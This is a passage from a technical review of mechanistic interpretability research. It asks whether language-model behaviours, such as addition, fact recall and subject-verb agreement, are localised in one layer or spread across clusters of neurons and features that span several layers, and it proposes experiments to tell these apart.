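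The final score was 0.4 × gap + 0.3 × quality of the parcels' descriptions + 0.3 × (1 − redundancy), with each part rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the candidates. It peaked at 0.771 for 270 parcels. Because of the rescaling, the score ranks the candidates but doesn't measure how good the parcels are in absolute terms. A language model supplied the quality ratings and confirmed which descriptions were redundant, so 60 percent of the score depends on how well the parcels can be described. Since 270 is close to the largest number tried, 400 parcels might have scored higher.

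To test stability, the researchers repeated the clustering with 16 settings and matched each parcel to its closest counterpart. They measured agreement as the number of features in both parcels divided by the number in at least one. Agreement averaged 0.786 across all pairs of settings, and every pair agreed far better than random parcels of the same sizes. The number of rounds made almost no difference, but the amount of compression mattered more. The compression level used for the published map gave an agreement of 0.725 with the maps that kept more of the variance. Two parcels of 82 features with that agreement would share about 69.

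All 16 settings used the same layer penalty, however. The parcels are fairly stable given that penalty, but we don't know how far they would spread across layers without it.

### The persistence problem

A parcel can span many layers even if only one of them computes what its features represent. Suppose the MLP in layer 4 writes a direction that represents "these statements contradict each other", and no later layer changes it. The direction stays in the residual stream, so the autoencoders for layers 4 to 15 may each learn a feature for it. These twelve features are active on the same sentences, so their similarity is close to 1. The layer penalty between the two most distant features is only 0.11, so all twelve will probably end up in one parcel.

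The same problem affected AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units, which were entries of the residual stream. It is less serious for neurons. A neuron in layer 10 may respond to a direction that layer 4 wrote, but it also adds its own output, so a cluster with neurons in both layers at least includes computation in both.

The contradiction parcel could span layers 4 to 7 because the residual stream carried one signal forward, or because the four layers each processed contradictions in turn. Comparing the features' write directions could help distinguish these explanations. If features in neighboring layers have nearly the same write direction and the same activity, they are probably a single signal carried forward.

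Persistence also complicates NeuroCogMap's measure of connections between parcels. The measure is the average cosine between the write directions of features in one parcel and the read directions of later features in the other, much like a virtual weight. But a feature in layer 4 and its copy in layer 5 will usually score highly, because the copy reads what is already in the residual stream. If the two features land in different parcels, the parcels will look connected even though neither uses the other's output for anything new.

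The steering experiments have a related difficulty. To strengthen a parcel, the researchers added the write directions of all its features to the stream, each at its own layer and scaled by the feature's highest observed activation. To suppress it, they subtracted the same directions. If a parcel contains four copies of one direction in layers 4 to 7, the stream receives that direction four times by layer 7. Parcels that span more layers may therefore have larger effects simply because steering them changes the stream more.

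In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the parcel most strongly linked to an ability lowered the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens by 1.08, compared with 0.17 for unrelated parcels. The researchers had chosen the links partly by how much steering a parcel changed the answers, which accounts for some of this difference. They also steered up to six parcels at once to make models refuse harmful requests. On one set of requests, the refusal rate rose from 38.3 to 98.6 percent in Gemma2-2B, but only from 72.4 to 79.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. These results show that parcels affect behavior, but not that more than one layer was needed, because the researchers steered all of a parcel's layers together.

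### Breaking up the weights

Parameter components largely avoid the persistence problem. If a direction passes through a layer unchanged, the layer's weights don't carry it, so that layer adds no component to the cluster. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each with one read vector and one write vector. These work like a neuron's read and write directions, but without an activation function between them. In an MLP's input matrix, a subcomponent reads one direction of the residual stream and can pass the result to many neurons, so it doesn't have to correspond to any single neuron.

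The method also trains a small network to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, from 0 to 1, on each input. During training, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, so one with an importance of 0.2 keeps between 20 and 100 percent of its strength. Training penalizes both changes in the model's output and high importance, so a subcomponent should score highly only if the model needs it on that input.

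Each subcomponent lies in a single matrix, so a mechanism that uses several layers appears as several subcomponents, and somebody has to group them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey could group them by eye because they knew the mechanisms of their toy models.

Christensen and Smith (2025) recovered a two-layer mechanism this way in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They trained a transformer with two attention layers to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token that followed it. The first layer has to record which token came after the marker, and the second has to retrieve it. The decomposition found one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and eleven in the sixth, which carries the token's identity. Both layers are necessary, unlike in the "an" community, where the neurons can substitute for each other, but the researchers designed the task to need two steps.

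They also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. The model needed 96 subcomponents for the two sentences. Suppressing one or two of those in the layer-0 MLP greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport for one athlete and left the other athlete's largely unaffected. So a group of subcomponents spread across many matrices can still depend heavily on one layer.

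### Clustering subcomponents across layers

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, automates the grouping. It computes the Pearson correlation between each pair of subcomponents' importance scores over many inputs, builds a graph from the correlations, and applies spectral clustering to it. For example, suppose subcomponent A is important on 10 percent of tokens, and B is important on half of those tokens and nowhere else. If the scores are all 0 or 1, their correlation is 0.69. If B were important on just as many tokens but independently of A, the correlation would be zero.

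This is a better starting point than correlating activations, because a subcomponent that is active without affecting the model's output should have low importance. But two subcomponents can be important on the same tokens even if neither uses the other's output.

In synthetic models with known circuits, the method recovered the true groups, including links between layers. In small language models, it found multi-layer clusters whose most strongly activating examples suggested consistent functions, such as tracking the main people or things in a text and handling verb tense. The paper presents these clusters as hypotheses for later causal tests, so for now they satisfy only the membership criterion.

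In a small model, a cluster can easily span several layers by chance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model, and of the 9,972 subcomponents in use, 37 percent were in the first layer and 35 percent in the last. Two subcomponents drawn at random would be in different layers about 70 percent of the time, and five would span 2.8 layers on average. Counting matrices instead of layers could be misleading, because each layer of this model has six decomposed matrices, and a cluster could involve all six and still be confined to one layer.

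Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents with a different method, which looks for the shortest description of what the model uses. Each time a group is important, it adds log₂(k) + α × r to the description's length, where k is the number of groups, r is the number of subcomponents in the group, and α sets how much each subcomponent adds. Merging two subcomponents that are often important together can shorten the description because they no longer have to be named separately, but the description then includes both even when only one is important.

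Two subcomponents that are important equally often merge if α is below c/(1 − c) × log₂(k)/2, where k is the number of groups and c is the share of the tokens on which one is important that the other is important on too. With 10,000 groups, they merge when α is below about 6.6 if c is 0.5, and below about 60 if c is 0.9. The rule does not take layers into account, unlike NeuroCogMap's.

In practice, the researchers rarely used clustering, because most subcomponents were interpretable alone. This suggests that clustering is less necessary for interpretation when the units are well chosen. The model's behaviors could still span several layers, because a step can be easy to understand even if the behavior depends on several other steps elsewhere.

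Clusters built from importance scores also depend on how accurate the scores are. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with non-zero importance, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94. They also searched for the most damaging ways to weaken the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. A short search produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, but one eight times as long produced 25. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. (The researchers don't consider complete resistance to such searches desirable, since the worst combinations may have little to do with how the model normally works.)

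The pieces also changed when the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starts. The closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.28 for subcomponents and 0.32 for components that combine several of them. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01, so the runs partly agreed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, the layers a cluster spans could differ between them, and researchers should check the span over several runs.

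### One network per layer

*The Connectome of a Large Language Model* also uses units tied to computation in one layer, in this case transcoder features. Transcoders are like sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Their features therefore represent what the MLP does, and a direction that the residual stream only carries past the MLPs doesn't need a feature in every layer. The study recorded 16,384 features per layer in two small Gemma 3 models over a million tokens, then linked features that were active together.

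However, it built a separate network for each layer, so none of its communities can cross layers. It measures coupling between layers separately and finds that the coupling doesn't simply rise or fall with depth. NeuroCogMap pools the layers, but its features can persist from one layer to the next, so a cluster may span layers only because it contains the same feature repeated. Pooling transcoder features from all layers would avoid both problems, although features could still be active together just because they respond to the same text.

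### Features that span layers from the start

Crosscoders represent a direction that persists across layers as a single feature. A crosscoder reads the residual stream at several layers and reconstructs it at all of them from one shared set of features. Each feature has one activation but a separate write vector for every layer. The contradiction direction from the earlier example could be one feature, with write vectors that are near zero before layer 4 and similar to one another from layer 4 to layer 15.

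The lengths of a feature's write vectors show how strongly it is present in each layer, but the changes in the vectors between layers are better evidence of where the model computes it. Suppose a feature's vectors all point the same way in four successive layers. If their lengths are 0, 1, 1 and 1, the second layer probably wrote the whole feature, and the residual stream carried it forward. If the lengths are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the feature is again present in three layers, but all three seem to have contributed to it.

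Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used to trace circuits, instead describe what the MLPs add to the residual stream. Each feature reads the input to one layer's MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. If later MLPs add nothing related to a feature, its write vectors for those layers can be zero, so a feature doesn't span many layers just because it persists in the residual stream.

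Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. The report tested it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Some of the transcoder's features behaved differently. One influential feature in layer 8 promoted numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favor 62 even if the war began in 1790.

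A feature in layer 0 of this model can write to all twelve layers, while one in layer 8 can write to at most four, so early features can span more layers by design. Goodfire summed each feature's write vectors across all layers before measuring its effect on the predicted year, which gives the feature's total direct effect but not each layer's contribution.

Even a layer-by-layer measurement could be misleading, because a cross-layer transcoder can merge separate steps. Suppose the MLP in layer 8 detects a starting year, and the MLP in layer 9 uses that result to promote larger numbers. Both outputs are predictable from the input to layer 8, so one feature can represent both. The same feature could also represent two MLPs that each detect the year independently and promote larger numbers. Switching off layer 8's contribution would stop layer 9 from promoting larger numbers only in the first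 case. The feature's write vectors could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires intervening on the original model.

Some of the writing may reflect the transcoder's own errors. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to reproduce a model's final predictions. Those trained on the original residual stream did much worse when they read a stream that contained errors from earlier transcoders, and the reverse was also true. The mismatch multiplied the added prediction error by 3 to 20 for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. The transcoders had apparently adapted to the particular inputs they were trained on, in addition to imitating the MLPs. Cross-layer transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output rather than the final prediction, which may reduce the problem.

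## What multi-layer clusters mean for localised circuits

Researchers who call a behavior localised may mean that a few components at one depth produce it (strong localisation) or that a few components produce it, wherever in the network they are (weak localisation). The six neurons that promote vowel-initial words after "an" are in six different layers, which contradicts strong localisation. They fit weak localisation well, since they are only six of nearly 460,000 neurons.

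Under strong localisation, anyone who wants to change or monitor a model would need to work on only one layer. Under weak localisation, they would first have to find every member of the cluster, and missing one could leave the behaviour intact.

### Facts in the middle layers

The best-known claims of localisation concern facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons", individual MLP neurons that affect whether a model states a particular fact. That year, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, the method that Helm-Burger adapted to individual neurons, to look for where models recall facts. Their results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, and editing the weights there could make a model state a different fact.

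Later work weakened this picture. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) cites follow-up studies suggesting that models can store facts across layers, with different components handling the instruction and the recall. Li and Subramani cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. They also cite evidence that edits can change more than the intended fact.

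The residual stream helps explain why editing a layer can change a model's answer even when that layer didn't help recall it. Suppose layer 8 recalls "Paris" and writes a direction for it, which the stream carries to the final layer. An edit at layer 15 that subtracts this direction and adds one for "Rome" would change the answer.

### Four reasons for a function to span layers

Suppose a cluster has one early neuron and one late neuron. The intact model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by 4 logits (logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). Without the two neurons, the preference is only 1. At least four arrangements would fit:

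- **Successive steps.** The early neuron computes an intermediate result that doesn't affect the answer directly. The late neuron turns it into 3 logits.
- **Repeated reinforcement.** Each neuron reads how strongly the stream already favors the answer and adds the same amount again, so the preference goes from 1 to 2 to 4.
- **Backup after damage.** The early neuron supplies all 3 logits. The late neuron is idle, but supplies 2.5 if the early one fails.
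- **Shared input.** Both neurons respond to the same earlier signal, such as the token "an", and each adds 1.5 without reading the other's output.

| Arrangement | Loss without the early neuron | Loss without the late neuron | Loss without both | Late neuron's contribution once the early one is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive steps | 3 | 3 | 3 | Falls from 3 to 0 |
| Repeated reinforcement | 2 | 2 | 3 | Falls from 2 to 1 |
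| Backup after damage | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | Rises from 0 to 2.5 |
| Shared input | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Stays at 1.5 |

Removing both neurons causes a 3-logit drop in every case, so ablating a whole cluster can't distinguish the arrangements. The last column is the most informative, but it requires measuring the late neuron as well as the model's answer.

The choice of measure can also make independent neurons look like backups for each other. Suppose two neurons each independently add 3 logits to the same one of two possible tokens, and nothing else favors either token. The intact model gives the favored token a probability of 99.8 percent. Removing one neuron lowers this to 95.3 percent, and removing both lowers it to 50 percent. The KL divergence is about 0.04 for removing either neuron and 0.68 for removing both, almost nine times the sum of the separate effects. This happens because either neuron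 alone is enough to keep the probability high, even though neither compensates for the other's removal. Shilov and colleagues measured the redundancy of the "an" community with KL divergence, so it could partly reflect this effect.

### Backups and counterweights

Some models compensate for damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help produce "Mary". The model originally preferred the right name by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads changed this by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

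Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant component in the intact model, and likewise have no effect when ablated alone. Ablating one neuron or one layer at a time can therefore miss a redundant group entirely, since removing the main component does little if a dormant backup takes over. Testing every pair of neurons is impractical, because Llama-3.1-8B has over 100 billion pairs.

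Their solution is to remove the known group first, then measure how much more damage ablating each other component does than it did in the intact model. This measure ranked a real backup head above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers first removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Freezing the backups at their original outputs after removing the three main heads sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, so the change in the backups' output contributes to the repair.

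These experiments used attention heads, but the proof implies that grouping neurons by their influence in the intact model will leave out any perfectly dormant backups.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes the claim that backups lie dormant. The study asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. The researchers gradually changed the core's signal from its normal value, through zero, to the value for the opposite answer, and measured what later components contributed at each value.

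A component's contribution followed a straight line, own + γ × λ, where own is its contribution without the core's signal, γ is a fixed slope, and λ is the strength of that signal (1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal removed, −1 with it reversed). If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is removed. An ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that had switched on, although its way of responding to the core had not changed. The paper calls components with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope, which pass the core's signal on, relays.

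Of 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a clear slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions partly reflect the selection, which required each component's weights to promote or suppress words about truth or falsity. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), whereas a backup that switched on only after serious damage would have shown a bend.

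A counterweight and its core would probably influence many of the same predictions, so a method that ignores the sign of the influence could put them in one multi-layer cluster.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Removing a layer from the middle of a model usually doesn't ruin it, which suggests that most behaviors don't depend on long chains of steps. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely increased the model's prediction error.

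Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that neighboring layers often don't depend on each other's output. Damaging the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models.

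To explain the pattern, Lad and colleagues proposed that a model works in four overlapping stages. It first combines tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then converts these into predictions, and finally sharpens the predictions by suppressing unsuitable ones. They compared the third stage to a vote among many small subnetworks, where losing one subnetwork rarely changes the outcome.

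Newer work supports the idea that late layers work largely in parallel. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B on math problems could considerably change the prediction at the current token but had little effect on predictions for later tokens. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but apparently the same number regardless of how many steps a problem required. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in protein models, where skipping many of the late layers had only minor effects on later computation. The pattern was clearer in larger models.

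These averages are weak evidence about any particular behavior. If one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, deleting one layer could remove all of a model's arithmetic ability and still leave 99.9 percent of its accuracy on ordinary text.

### Addition in layer 18

Arithmetic also provides the best case for strong localisation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums of numbers up to 100. The model answers the month question by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

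The researchers located the addition in three steps:

1. At each layer, they searched for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. To test them, they copied only those directions from one prompt to another. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".
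2. They compared the results before and after each MLP. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, swapping the inputs worked more than 95 percent of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, success for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while swapping the answer now worked almost perfectly.
3. They looked for neurons in that MLP whose write directions lie largely within the directions that carry the answer. For plain addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed a cutoff that the researchers chose by eye. The neurons they found for the other tasks were all among these 28, except for one.

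They then set either the 28 neurons or all the others in layer 18 to zero:

| Task | Intact accuracy | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (1–7 days ahead) | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months (1–12 ahead) | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours (1–24 ahead) | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

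Removing the 28 neurons hurts performance, which shows that layer 18 matters for these tasks. It is therefore not trivial that the model keeps most of its accuracy with only those neurons. The neurons also mattered for reworded questions.

The 28 neurons form six clusters according to how often their activity repeats as the sum increases. Neurons with a period of 10 respond similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24, while two neurons with a period of 2 distinguish odd sums from even ones. Zeroing those two makes the model favor neighboring answers more. Grouping the neurons by their write directions recovers the same six clusters. All six clusters are in layer 18, but only neurons in that layer were candidates.

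This is strong localisation of one step, but the whole behavior still spans many layers. Attention delivers the number of months to the last token around layer 15, and later layers convert the sum to a month. The conversion can fail even when the sum is correct. For month questions that the model got wrong, copying its internal result into a plain addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases. For example, the model had worked out that 10 + 20 is 30 but couldn't turn 30 into the right month.

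The 28 neurons also don't do all the adding. Without them, but with all the other layers intact, the model still got 24 percent of the sums right, far more than it would by guessing. Shilov and colleagues' addition community, which comes from the same model, includes neurons from layer 19 as well as layer 18.

### Small circuits at many depths

Grammar fits weak localisation better. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by attribution on 300 sentence pairs for each of four patterns, then tested the top-ranked neurons on 40 new pairs.

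Two scores measure how well a circuit accounts for the model's choice of verb. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is held at its average. For example, the preference might be 5 logits in the full model, 4.6 with only the circuit intact, and 1 with every neuron held at its average. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. Completeness is the same fraction when the circuit's neurons are held at their averages and the rest are left intact, so a good circuit scores near zero.

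About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be even smaller. Circuits made from components of the MLPs' outputs, the kind of unit used in Liu and colleagues' functional networks, had to be around a hundred times larger.

The important neurons are spread across the model's depth more evenly than the other units tested. For sentences like the one about the secretaries, the strongest neurons at the subject are in layers 12 to 25, and many respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, the strongest neurons are mostly in later layers, including several in layers 29 to 31 that respond to pronouns or forms of "be". The model seems to identify the subject's number first and select the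 verb later. But some neurons don't fit this division. For example, one in layer 19 is among the most important at the subject, the preposition after it and the last word.

### Do the same neurons recur?

A circuit can be small on every input and still contain different neurons each time. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 percent of units with the highest attribution. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the examples.

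The researchers used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching. "Reuse" in the table is the share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy the model loses on a task when they ablate that task's circuit instead of another task's.

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
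|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The high reuse of large components isn't good evidence for localisation. With integrated gradients, MLPs make up 83 to 100 percent of each task circuit in Gemma 2 2B. The model has only 26 MLPs, and a circuit containing 10 percent of its components has about 24 components. The procedure therefore selects most of the MLPs, at nearly every depth, whatever the task.

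Neurons give the opposite result. Those that recur are fairly specific to their task, but they make up only a small part of what the model uses on any one example. Ten percent of neurons is nearly 23,000 per example in Llama-3.2-3B, so many of them probably have little influence and may change from one example to the next for that reason. But even in smaller circuits, neurons were reused much less than large components.

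Recurring units may not be the ones that solve the task, either. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left the model's accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each example's own top features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20. The recurring features apparently represent the sentence pattern, while the features that pick out the name vary between examples. A method that clusters units that are repeatedly important together could therefore find what the prompts have in common instead of how the model answers them.

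### From a cluster to a circuit

Even a cluster with the right neurons isn't a circuit, because it doesn't specify how they are connected. Six neurons in six different layers have 15 possible direct links, from each earlier neuron to each later one. Each link may or may not matter, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible wiring diagrams. One is a chain through all six neurons, and another has no links at all, as in the shared-input arrangement.

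Layer order only slightly constrains how the neurons in a cluster might be connected. At a single token position, a neuron in an earlier layer can affect one in a later layer but not the reverse, so we know which direction a link would run. We don't know whether the link exists, whether it excites or suppresses the later neuron, or whether it passes through attention to another token. To describe a cluster as a circuit, we also have to specify a behavior and a set of inputs, since the same neurons may be connected in one context and not in another.

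Arora and colleagues also estimated the links between neurons. They started with the 1,000 most influential neurons and computed how much of each one's effect on the answer passes through each later neuron. Their best method counts only direct links, excluding effects that pass through other MLPs on the way. The resulting circuit needed about 100,000 links to reach more than 80 percent faithfulness. Subject–verb agreement may therefore involve few neurons but many links, so a list of 200 neurons doesn't fully show how complex the mechanism is.

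Researchers can test for a direct link between two neurons by changing only what the later neuron receives from the earlier one. If the later neuron's activation doesn't change, the two have no direct link on that input, though they may still belong to the same cluster.

### Do later neurons only repeat the signal?

A defender of strong localisation can reply that, in a multi-layer cluster, a few neurons in one layer may compute the answer, and the neurons in later layers may read it from the residual stream and write it again. The relays in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* show that later neurons can behave partly like this.

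Ablating the source is not enough to test the idea. If the later neurons lose some of their activity, they might be repeating its signal, or they might be using it for a further step. If the answer survives, they might have computed it independently, or they might be backups. The experiment has to separate what the later neurons receive from the source from what they get elsewhere:

1. Choose two prompts with different answers and record each neuron's activation on both.
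2. Set the suspected source to the midpoint between its two activations on both prompts, so that it no longer distinguishes them.
3. Check whether the later neurons still differ between the prompts. If they do, they have information from somewhere else.
4. With the source still at the midpoint, swap the later neurons' activations between the prompts. Any effect on the answer comes from this other information.

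*Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses a similar design, and its results don't support the simplest version of the reply. The straight lines fitted much better when the researchers allowed later components to have information about the answer that didn't come from the core. The median R² rose from 0.50–0.76 to 0.82–0.91 across the four models. Many later components therefore did more than repeat the core's signal. However, the other information could come from a few neurons in one layer that the study didn't identify as part of the core.

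Addition would be a good case to test next because researchers have already identified a likely source and some possible repeaters. One could hold Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons in layer 18 at the midpoint between two sums and check whether the layer-19 neurons in Shilov and colleagues' community still distinguish the sums. If they don't, they depend on layer 18 for the result, and swapping their activations in the intact model would show how much they contribute to the answer. If they do, and can still change the answer, at least some of the addition takes place outside those 28 neurons.
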